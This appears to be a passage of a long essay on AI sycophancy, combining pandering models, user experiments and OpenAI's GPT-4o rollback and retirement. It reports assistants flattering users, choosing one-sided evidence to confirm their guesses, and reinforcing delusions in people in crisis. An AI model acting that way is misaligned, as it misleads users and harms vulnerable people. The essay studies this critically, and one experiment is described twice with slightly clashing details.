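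Warren was pandering, which means choosing what the people judging one's conduct currently approve of, even though one's own better information suggests that something else would serve them better. In a model that the political scientists Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts published in a 2001 paper, a leader who knows that a popular policy is bad for voters may choose it anyway, because voters may not learn the consequences before they vote. Shotts and Scott Ashworth later described this incentive as an unequal burden of proof. Voters re-elect a leader who makes a popular choice unless events prove him wrong, but they re-elect one who makes an unpopular choice only if events prove him right. If the facts seldom come out in time, the popular choice is safer even for a leader who thinks it is probably a mistake.

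Gersen and Stephenson (2023) point out in *Over-Accountability* that even fully rational voters will sometimes reward bad actions if they lack information, in which case holding officials to account makes them behave worse.

In Maskin and Tirole's model, whether an official follows public opinion or does what is best for voters depends on how likely voters are to learn before the election whether she chose well. She knows which of two actions is better for them, while they only have an opinion about it. If staying in office is worth four times as much to her as getting her way on one decision, always following public opinion is stable when that chance is below 37.5 per cent, and always doing what is best for voters is stable when it is above 25 per cent. Between the two figures, either pattern can persist. When the chance is high enough, even an official who doesn't share voters' interests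 does what is best for them. Maskin and Tirole call this forward-looking pandering, because she is trying to please voters as they will be once they know the facts.

When officials always follow public opinion, voters also can't tell the good ones from the bad ones, because they all act alike. Voters get the same decisions they would have made themselves. Similarly, someone whose assistant always agreed with her would be no better advised than if she had asked nobody, even if she paid $20 a month for it.

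### The choice in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. A user asks an AI assistant about a plan she likes, and the assistant estimates a 90 per cent chance that the plan is a mistake. The developer can train the assistant to tell her so or to agree with her. Let r be the probability that she finds out whether the plan is a mistake before she next decides whether to renew her subscription. If she finds out, she keeps the assistant if it was right and drops it if it was wrong. If she doesn't, she is certain to keep an assistant that agreed with her, but has only a 60 per cent chance of keeping one that disagreed, because the disagreement annoyed her.

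An assistant that agrees keeps her with probability 0.1r + (1 − r), and one that disagrees keeps her with probability 0.9r + 0.6(1 − r). Agreeing therefore wins when

0.4(1 − r) > 0.8r,

which is true whenever r is below one third.

| Chance that she learns the truth in time | Chance of keeping her by agreeing | Chance of keeping her by disagreeing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 63% |
| One third | 70% | 70% |
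| 50% | 55% | 75% |
| 90% | 19% | 87% |

Making the assistant more certain hardly changes this. If there were a 99 per cent chance that the plan was a mistake, agreeing would still do better whenever r was below 29 per cent. The user's reaction to disagreement matters far more. If the assistant disagreed so tactfully that the probability of her keeping it rose from 0.6 to 0.9, agreeing would do better only when r was below 11 per cent.

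A user also has to connect the outcome with the advice. If she remembers what the assistant told her only half the time, the truth has to come out two times in three before honesty is the better strategy. She may also check the advice badly. Ashworth and Shotts found that press scrutiny usually discourages pandering but can encourage it when the press makes mistakes, because a leader may fear that journalists will wrongly attack an unpopular choice that is right. Similarly, someone who dislikes an assistant's honest answer may ask a second chatbot, and if that one is sycophantic, she will conclude that the first was wrong.

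How soon users find out that an assistant was wrong depends on what they use it for. They quickly notice when code fails, but someone who ends a friendship on an assistant's advice may never learn what would have happened if she hadn't. This suggests that users can discipline assistants fairly well over code but poorly over personal advice.

Pandering also complicates the earlier argument that a firm with valuable customers has more reason to be careful. Suppose the developer would give up $5 to avoid misleading this user, out of pride or principle. When r is 10 per cent, agreeing with her raises the chance of renewal by 28 points. If her renewal is worth $10 to the developer, the extra chance is worth $2.80, so the developer prefers to be honest. If it is worth $240, the extra chance is worth about $67, so the developer prefers to agree. A larger margin therefore deters a developer from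 cutting costs in ways users can't see, but makes it more tempted to flatter them when the truth comes out slowly.

Maskin and Tirole show that an official who must win re-election has less reason to pay for research into which action is best, and more reason to pay for opinion polls. An AI developer can similarly spend its money on finding out which of two replies users like or which is right, and users' renewals may depend mostly on whether they like the replies.

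Canes-Wrone and Shotts looked for pandering in 235 US presidential budget proposals made between 1972 and 1999. According to Newswise's *Presidential Responsiveness in Election Year Politics*, presidents whose approval ratings were well above or below average were the most willing to take unpopular positions. A president who is far ahead can take an unpopular position and still win, while one who is far behind may need an unpopular choice to turn out well. If AI companies behave similarly, they should be most tempted to flatter users when several assistants are about equally good and users could easily choose any of them.

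### What people choose in experiments

Theory can show when flattery would be profitable, but researchers have to measure how much users like it. Until recently, they mostly tested models without involving users. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the measures it reviewed tested how people perceive sycophantic answers. Several newer experiments do test this, and their results seem to conflict.

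*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports how 11 AI models responded to 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The researchers chose posts whose top comment said that the writer had. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases.

They then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined they had written such a post and read an AI response that either supported them or told them they were in the wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot had instructions to treat the user's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

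After the live conversations, people who had used the agreeable chatbot rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right than people who had used the critical one, and were 10 per cent less willing to apologize or make amends. Yet they trusted their chatbot more and rated its answers 9 per cent higher for quality. They also rated their likelihood of using it again 13 per cent higher, which is about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale and doesn't mean that 13 per cent more people would have come back. The difference was also 13 per cent in the experiment with imagined disputes.

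Participants described the agreeable chatbot as fair and objective, and mentioned objectivity about as often as people who had used the critical one. Many of them therefore probably didn't recognize the flattery. They might think less of an assistant if they realized it would have supported them whatever they had done.

However, the alternative in this experiment was a chatbot instructed to find fault. Some of the preference may be a dislike of criticism that was decided in advance. People comparing the leading assistants don't face that choice, because commercial models endorse their users about as often as the agreeable chatbot did.

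Naveed and Fain instructed OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy ahead of agreement, to disagree when it had grounds to, and to stay respectful. They compared this accuracy-first version with the ordinary model, a mildly sycophantic version and an extremely sycophantic one. Two hundred people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the four versions.

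On five-point scales, the accuracy-first version scored 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, while the ordinary model scored 4.41 and 4.26. The accuracy-first version scored lower even though truthfulness is one of the qualities people mention most often when researchers ask what they want from AI. However, neither sycophantic version got significantly better ratings than the ordinary model.

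In separate tests, where a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version still gave the right answer at the end 81.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.6 per cent for the ordinary model and 8.7 per cent for the extremely sycophantic one. All four versions did about equally well on general knowledge questions when nobody argued with them. The participants never saw these results, so their ratings don't show that they would knowingly accept more mistakes in return for a more pleasant conversation.

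In a second study, 198 people drafted two emails and got feedback on them from one of the four versions. When they revised, people with the accuracy-first version added about 15 words on average, while those with the ordinary model added 9. Another AI model graded the final emails and found no detectable difference in quality between the versions. People who preferred gentler feedback therefore lost little by getting it, though a short email to a landlord is probably too easy a task to reveal much.

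About 50 people discussed policy with each version, so Naveed and Fain could have missed a small advantage for extra flattery. They also didn't vary disagreement and tone separately. The accuracy-first version trailed by more on respect than on trust, which suggests that its manner was part of the problem. If so, a developer might be able to make a frank assistant popular by having it disagree more tactfully, as the assistant in the worked example does.

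*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which people liked a more flattering chatbot slightly less than an ordinary one. In March 2026, 1,510 US adults each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money, how much to give a stranger and how to estimate a tax bill. Real money was at stake in 24 of the 30. For each decision, a participant first said which way she was leaning. She then decided either alone or after a chat of about three minutes with one of two chatbots, an ordinary one or one with an extra instruction to help her feel confident in her leaning. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62 per cent of its arguments supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77 per cent for the one with the extra instruction.

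After each chat, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one or a different one for a later decision. The researchers carried out one of these choices for 1 per cent of participants, which gave everybody a small reason to answer truthfully. On five-point scales, participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They chose to keep the same chatbot about 65 per cent of the time, and the extra flattery lowered that share by 1.5 percentage points.

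These effects are tiny, and the last is only marginally significant. Given sampling error, the true effect on choices is probably between a three-point fall and no change, so it is unlikely that users in this setting wanted much more flattery than they were getting. The model mattered more. People who got GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o, without knowing which it was, were five to six points more likely to choose it again.

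The ordinary chatbot also helped people decide. It reduced errors on tasks that had a right answer and brought people who had been leaning in opposite directions closer together, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted that the chatbot would push such people further apart. The more sycophantic chatbot had no significant effect in either direction. Participants rated both chatbots straight after deciding, so they seem to have noticed which conversation was more informative before seeing how their decisions turned out.

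Conlon and Schwardmann then sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but none was as one-sided as their more sycophantic chatbot. One-sidedness has risen slightly since 2024, though the increase is too small to distinguish from chance. If it were real and continued, models would take about ten years to match that chatbot. The companies therefore don't appear to be in a race to flatter users, at least in their models' first replies to questions about economic decisions. This trend could still miss a brief lapse in one product, such as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

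### Why the experiments disagree

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tests fairly directly whether users prefer a chatbot that flatters them to one that challenges them. In the study, 500 people briefly discussed a personal situation with three unlabelled chatbots. One affirmed their views, another questioned those views, and the third was neutral. The researchers used a second pass to remove affirming language from the neutral chatbot's replies, because an ordinary model affirms users without being asked. When participants chose which chatbot they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 per cent picked the sycophantic one, compared with about 33 per cent expected by chance.

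So some people do like affirmation and aren't merely avoiding criticism. Those who chose the sycophantic chatbot tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

The experiments fit together better once one looks at what each version was competing against.

| Experiment | Subject | Less agreeable version | More agreeable version | Which people preferred |
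|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, 1,604 people | Personal conflicts | Told users they were in the wrong | Endorsed users about as often as commercial models | More agreeable |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people | Personal situations | Neutral, or questioned users | Affirmed users | More agreeable |
| Naveed and Fain, 200 people | Policy questions | Accuracy-first | Ordinary model | More agreeable |
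| Naveed and Fain, the same people | Policy questions | Ordinary model | Sycophantic versions | No clear difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann, 1,510 people | Mostly economic decisions | Ordinary model | More sycophantic | Less agreeable, slightly |

People prefer an agreeable assistant to one that is less agreeable than the products they already use, but they gain little or nothing from one that is more agreeable than those products. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that today's models may already be close to users' "bliss point", the level of validation they like best. This would explain every row of the table. If models are already near that point, developers may already have benefited from flattery, since years of training on approval signals could have brought models there.

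Another possible explanation is that the subject of the conversation affects how much flattery people want. People deciding how to invest want to be right, but they may want to feel understood when they describe a quarrel with a sister. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were more likely to want a chatbot's help on tasks with a correct answer, and less likely to want it on moral ones. To separate the two explanations, researchers could offer people with a personal conflict a choice between an ordinary assistant and a more sycophantic one. If people chose the sycophantic one, the bliss point would depend on the subject, and developers would still gain from adding flattery to personal advice.

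Conlon and Schwardmann gave participants a choice with consequences, while some other experiments only asked people what they would do. This difference matters less because Conlon and Schwardmann's participants also answered rating questions much like those Cheng and colleagues asked, and again scored the more sycophantic chatbot lower. Their choice also had less at stake than a purchase, because it took effect for only one participant in a hundred and decided only one short chat. None of these experiments had participants decide whether to renew a subscription, which is what matters to a company's revenue.

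If users' taste for flattery has a limit, competition for their approval won't make assistants endlessly more sycophantic, but it may keep them as sycophantic as they are now. A developer that made its ordinary assistant behave like Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first version could expect user satisfaction to fall by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, and it could lose users to rivals that hadn't changed.

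Whether today's level of flattery is harmful depends on what it is compared with. People who used Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot made better decisions than people who had no chatbot. Cheng and colleagues found that an agreeable chatbot leaves people less willing to apologize than a critical one does, but they had no group without AI, so their results can't show that people would have been more willing to apologize without a chatbot.

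The bliss point is also an average, and tastes differ. In the Reddit discussions of ChatGPT described earlier, about as many comments welcomed the flattery as resented it. Suppose that 40 per cent of users would like their assistant to be more flattering, 40 per cent would like it to be less so, and the rest don't mind. A developer with one assistant for everybody has no reason to make it more or less flattering. A developer whose assistant remembers each user can please both groups by flattering those who enjoy it and being blunter with the others. The average level of flattery might not change, but the people most attached to validation would get more of it. Ibrahim and colleagues cite recent evidence that personalization can increase sycophancy.

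### Does the appeal wear off?

In the worked example, users stop rewarding flattery once they learn the truth often enough. People who use an assistant for weeks have more chances to notice that its encouragement was empty, so the preference they show for flattery in a single conversation might fade.

Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 US adults for three weeks. They randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, which the researchers chose because uncritical support could do harm.

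From the start, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood than people with the neutral one, and the gap widened over the three weeks, although the chatbot didn't remember earlier conversations. They also found it more helpful throughout. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to close friends and family. They were a little less satisfied with their social lives than people in the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others.

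The study's dropout rate also gives a rough measure of behaviour. About 16 per cent of those with a chatbot didn't complete all 12 sessions, and this share didn't differ significantly between the three kinds of chatbot, including the sycophantic and challenging ones. But the researchers paid participants and gave them a bonus for finishing, which probably kept many people going who would have stopped using a product they disliked.

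Three weeks may be too short for people to learn the truth, particularly about a friendship, and sycophancy can delay the discovery further. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) tested this by showing 557 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asking them to work out the rule behind the sequence. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even, but many people guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. Participants told a chatbot their guess, and it gave them another sequence that obeyed the rule.

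In one experiment, participants used a chatbot to help them work out a hidden rule for number sequences, which was simply "even numbers". If someone guesses "numbers that go up by two" and the chatbot offers 8, 10, 12, she becomes surer of her guess, although the sequence fits the real rule just as well. If it offers 2, 8, 14, she sees that she was wrong. Only 5.9 per cent of participants found the rule with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in its ordinary form, compared with 29.5 per cent when the chatbot showed random sequences of even numbers. The ordinary model also raised participants' confidence about as much as versions explicitly told to be sycophantic.

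This can happen even to a perfectly rational person. Batista and Griffiths prove that she will grow more certain without getting closer to the truth if she believes the chatbot's examples come from the world at large when it actually chose them to fit her guess. In the terms of the worked example, sycophancy lowers r, the chance that she learns the truth before she renews, and a lower r makes sycophancy more profitable.

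Praise seems to matter less than the choice of evidence. One version of the chatbot in the guessing game was told to praise participants enthusiastically but was given no instructions about which sequences to show. Of its users, 11.8 per cent found the rule, twice the share among users of the ordinary model. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly found that the share of supporting arguments in a conversation predicted its effect on people's decisions better than flattering language did.

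Users spot praise more easily than one-sided arguments, because its stock phrases stand out in a single answer. A user would notice that an assistant had left out the arguments against her plan only if she already knew them. A developer could therefore satisfy most of the people who complained by cutting the compliments, while its assistant kept selecting arguments that suited them.

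## What did the GPT-4o episodes show about user approval?

The GPT-4o episodes show what one company did with information about what users like, which experiments can't show. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after training it partly on users' ratings. Users objected to how much the update flattered them, and OpenAI withdrew it within days for that reason. In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which was known for flattery, with a less flattering model, and some users protested until they got GPT-4o back.

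### A flattering update that passed its tests

Much of what outsiders know about the first episode comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). To update a ChatGPT model, engineers take a base model, train it on examples of ideal answers and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The model's behavior depends on how much weight each signal gets.

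In an invented example, a user asks about a weak business plan, and the model can answer frankly or flatter her. The frank answer scores 8 out of 10 on the company's main signal and 5 on a signal from users' ratings, while the flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the users' signal has 20 per cent of the weight, the frank answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6, but at 40 per cent the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. Two changes that each moved 20 per cent of the weight to users' ratings would therefore look harmless when tested separately, but together they would lead the model to flatter users.

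OpenAI's April update to GPT-4o combined several changes, meant among other things to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but in its early assessment OpenAI said it believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also noticed that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse.

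The update did well in most of the checks before launch. Its results on fixed sets of questions generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version, judging by their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how they used it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Only the staff who try out each model by hand had doubts, and some of them said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update despite these doubts because of the positive signals from users.

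In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe the same decision using interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many candidate versions and tested the best few on users. One, which employees called HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

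OpenAI says its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. But three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up an internal chat channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. If they are right, somebody at OpenAI had specifically identified the problem before the launch.

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too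 much on short-term feedback".

The public may have caught what the A/B test missed because each participant in the test judged only the answers to their own questions, and a warm reply to a real question can look like a good answer. After the release, people could try absurd ideas on purpose and compare results, which made it obvious that ChatGPT would praise almost anything.

The people who complained may also not have been typical. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated the update, and neither of OpenAI's accounts gives ratings or usage figures from after the launch. Most users may still have liked the update when OpenAI withdrew it.

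The A/B result seems to conflict with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that people liked a more flattering chatbot slightly less. However, their two chatbots differed only in an instruction to flatter, while engineers had also worked on HH's science, coding and memory. Users may have come back to HH for those improvements, so the A/B test doesn't clearly show that flattery wins customers. OpenAI later investigated and concluded that training had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked, which does point to flattery.

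### The version OpenAI went back to

The restored version, which employees called GG, dated from late March. OpenAI told users that its behaviour was "more balanced", which was true compared with HH. But OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included GG. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG had caused no comparable outcry, probably because its flattery was less obvious.

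The reporters found nearly 50 cases in which someone had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation, and a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. Some people in this state came back every day for hours at a time, so they would have counted as satisfied users by the measure that had helped HH stand out.

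OpenAI had some evidence that heavy use was a bad sign. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. That doesn't show that ChatGPT made them unhappy, since unhappy people may use it more. In either case, how often people return is a poor guide to whether ChatGPT is doing them good. The safety researchers considered prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some colleagues thought the study was too small, and the idea made no progress for months.

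Adam Raine, a California teenager who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide, died on April 11, 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released the update that users rejected. His parents sued OpenAI in August, and PolitiFact reports that seven other parties sued in November over suicides and other mental health emergencies. By December 2026 the company faced 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

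Eight state attorneys general filed suits of their own on October 14, 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of the accusations resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta over teenagers' use of social media. Not all of these cases concern GPT-4o, and the courts have not yet decided how far developers are legally responsible for what their chatbots tell people. The families went to court over harm that had not shown up in users' approval.

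### The model users wanted back

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-5 validated people less and pushed back against delusions. That October, Stanford psychiatrists working with the non-profit Common Sense Media found that it recognized mental health problems better than GPT-4o did, but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

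OpenAI replaced its older models with GPT-5 without notice. The software developer Willison (2025) pointed out that there was no transition period, because accounts lost the older models as soon as they received GPT-5. Wu (2026) recounts in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration.

Users filled Altman's question-and-answer session on Reddit with complaints. One wrote that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend", according to TechRadar's *'We hear you'*. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression.

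Altman gave in on August 8, a day after GPT-5's launch. He promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers to the $20 Plus plan and to watch how much they used it before deciding how long to keep it. By August 12 it was available to all paying users, and he promised "plenty of notice" before any retirement. People on the free plan didn't get it back. Altman later admitted that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*).

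Some of the early anger was about a technical failure rather than GPT-4o's personality. The software that chose which version of GPT-5 should answer a question broke down for part of the first day. In a post that Willison reproduced, Altman said this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

### What the protesters said

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected the 1,482 English posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between August 6 and 14. The posts came from 381 accounts, and two researchers coded all of them by hand. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13 per cent described practical dependence, such as relying on it for creative work. Six per cent did both, so only about a third did either.

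Lai also tested what led disappointed users to protest. Among posts that mentioned losing a choice, 28 per cent made demands about users' rights, compared with 15 per cent of other posts, but they were hardly more likely to express grief. Of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced", 52 per cent made such demands, though this is a very small group. OpenAI might therefore have faced a smaller protest if it had kept GPT-4o as an option, even if people had missed it just as much when it was later retired.

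In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) compared 150 Japanese and English posts from the first 48 hours. Attachment was the main subject of 58 of the 74 Japanese posts (78 per cent) and 29 of the 76 English ones (38 per cent). Naito attributes the gap to a Japanese tendency to define oneself through relationships. More than nine tenths of the posts came from X, so the gap could also come from differences in who uses X in each country. The English figure is higher than Lai's, perhaps because Naito searched for words such as "4o" rather than a hashtag and coded the posts differently.

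Wu followed the movement for longer, collecting 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, to sort the posts into categories. About 23,000 posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or objecting to the changes, and a post could count in two categories.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
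|---|---|
| Trust or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No adequate substitute | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical values | 25% |
| Personal support and shared working history | 11% |

Demands that OpenAI explain itself or take responsibility appeared in slightly more posts (12,748) than demands for access to GPT-4o (11,613). These counts are provisional because Wu has checked only the coding of reasons, on 200 posts, and one human coder agreed only moderately with the AI models in most categories.

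All three studies sampled people who chose to post. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people, roughly 190 for every account in Wu's collection. The studies are therefore better evidence of why people protested than of what most attached users wanted.

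Many protesters said that the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this with 14 scripted conversations about topics such as grief, panic attacks and self-harm. They ran each conversation five times on each of three models, GPT-4o, the intermediate o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, for a total of 2,100 answers. An AI model scored every answer on a ten-point scale, using criteria from clinical psychology.

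| Average score out of 10 | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Noticing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy are too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-5-mini noticed crises better than GPT-4o, and the gap was much wider in some conversations than on average. When a child hinted at self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for its early replies, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. But GPT-5-mini was more willing to give advice that should have come from a professional. In the conversation about panic attacks, it scored about two points lower than GPT-4o for avoiding harmful advice.

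These results don't prove that the protesters imagined the change. Keeman and Keeman tested a small version of GPT-5 through the API, without ChatGPT's own instructions or its memory of the user, while paying subscribers were comparing GPT-4o with a larger model inside ChatGPT. A clinical score for empathy may also fail to capture the warmth and enthusiasm that users missed. Still, if the scores are roughly right, users noticed a change of manner but had little chance of noticing the most important improvement, because people who never mention self-harm don't see how the assistant responds to it.

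### Why the second protest failed

GPT-4o remained available in ChatGPT for another six months. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on February 13, along with several others. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that most people had moved to GPT-5.2.

The 0.1 per cent figure makes the group of GPT-4o users look smaller than it was. TechRadar's *I’m losing one of the most important people in my life* calculates that 0.1 per cent of 800 million weekly users is about 800,000 people, though the number would be lower if OpenAI meant a share of its daily users. Free users couldn't choose GPT-4o, so it is fairer to compare the group with subscribers. A month later OpenAI announced that it had 50 million subscribers, and 800,000 is 1.6 per cent of that. If all 800,000 paid $20 a month and left, OpenAI would lose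 about $190 million a year, nearly as much as its Pentagon contract could have brought in.

OpenAI was also partly responsible for the low share. It had made GPT-5 the default, and from September 2025 ChatGPT could switch sensitive or emotional conversations to another model even when the user had picked GPT-4o. This switching removed much of the reason to choose GPT-4o for people who valued it as a confidant.

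In Wu's data, posting peaked around the February retirement, above its high the previous August. Entrepreneur reported that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model, but this time OpenAI didn't give way. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in their customized versions of ChatGPT until April 3, which gave them seven weeks longer to adapt than individuals had.

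The protest was louder in February than in August but achieved less. In August OpenAI couldn't tell how many subscribers it might lose, and GPT-4o's replacement had just malfunctioned in public. By January it had months of data showing that few people chose the old model. Several wrongful-death suits had also named GPT-4o, which gave OpenAI a reason to withdraw it unrelated to demand. OpenAI had already given the protesters part of what they wanted, too. It says their feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which came with more personality and settings for warmth and enthusiasm.

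### What became of OpenAI's promises

After the April rollback, OpenAI promised to change how it trains, tests and announces its models. The table compares the main promises with what the company did over the following year.

| Promise in spring 2025 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before launch | The next default model, GPT-5, was less validating |
| Let doubts about behaviour block a launch, even when user data look good | Hard to check, because a launch that OpenAI blocks may leave no public trace |
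| Give more weight to long-term satisfaction than to short-term feedback | Outsiders can't see the weights |
| Announce even subtle changes | GPT-4o disappeared without notice in August 2025, and with 15 days' notice in February 2026 |
| Let users choose among default personalities | ChatGPT offered a choice by the autumn of 2025, and controls for warmth by January 2026 |

OpenAI also took steps that weren't on this list. ChatGPT began to suggest breaks during long sessions, and parents could receive an alert if a child talked about self-harm. The choice of personalities is the promise outsiders can most easily confirm, and also the one that users enjoy directly. Like an assistant that adapts to each user, that choice could give the most flattery to the people most attached to it.

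### Did users correct the fault or cause it?

On a favourable reading, users disciplined OpenAI quickly and well. A bad update passed the company's own tests, and the public found the problem in a weekend. OpenAI reversed the update, admitted the mistake, began to build sycophancy tests into its launches and replaced GPT-4o with a safer model in August. Few regulators could have acted as fast. But users corrected only the excess they could see. Their complaints led OpenAI to restore GG, which was still sycophantic, and it took emails from troubled users, research on heavy use and press reports to push the company further.

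On a less favourable reading, users' approval caused the fault. OpenAI had added their ratings to the training, chosen the version they preferred and overruled its own testers because users had reacted well to it. When it later offered a model that flattered people less, loyal users demanded GPT-4o back. This reading explains why the fault got through and why GPT-4o returned, but not why so many people objected to HH. It is also unfair to some of the protesters, who had built their work around GPT-4o or resented losing a choice they were paying for.

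Both readings can be right, because OpenAI was getting different kinds of feedback from different people. Ratings and return visits show whether each person liked their own conversation. Public complaints come from people who have thought about how ChatGPT treats everybody, or who feel strongly enough to speak. In April, the complaints led OpenAI to correct behaviour that the ratings had encouraged. In August, the complaints and the return visits favoured the same model, and users' reactions gave OpenAI no sign that it was the less safe one.

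In both episodes, OpenAI reversed course mainly because users complained, which Hirschman calls "voice", rather than cancelled. Monthly subscriptions renew about every 30 days, so only about one subscriber in eight would have had to decide whether to pay again in the four days between the start of the April release and the start of the rollback. In August, Altman gave way within a day. Ticong (2025) reports in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* that some people did cancel, but OpenAI couldn't yet have known how many would.

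The protesters seldom discussed leaving, either. Only 2.3 per cent of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives, such as moving to another company's model. Lai suggests that people who saw GPT-4o as a unique companion couldn't imagine taking it elsewhere, so their only option was to put pressure on OpenAI. Wu's figure probably understates departures, because someone who had already moved to Claude had little reason to keep posting under a hashtag about saving GPT-4o.

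The clearest sign of OpenAI responding to the fear of losing customers came in October 2025, and it suggested that this fear could work against safety changes. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told all employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He said the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI could pursue that goal without flattery, by making ChatGPT more useful, but daily return visits were also one of the reasons it had chosen the April update.

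## Do public leaderboards measure quality or popularity?

OpenAI kept its user tests private, so outsiders learned the results only after the April update had gone wrong. Preference leaderboards, which rank AI models by people's votes between two anonymous answers, collect similar information in public. The best known is Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It was later renamed LMArena, then Arena in January 2026. By its own count, it had more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes by June 2026.

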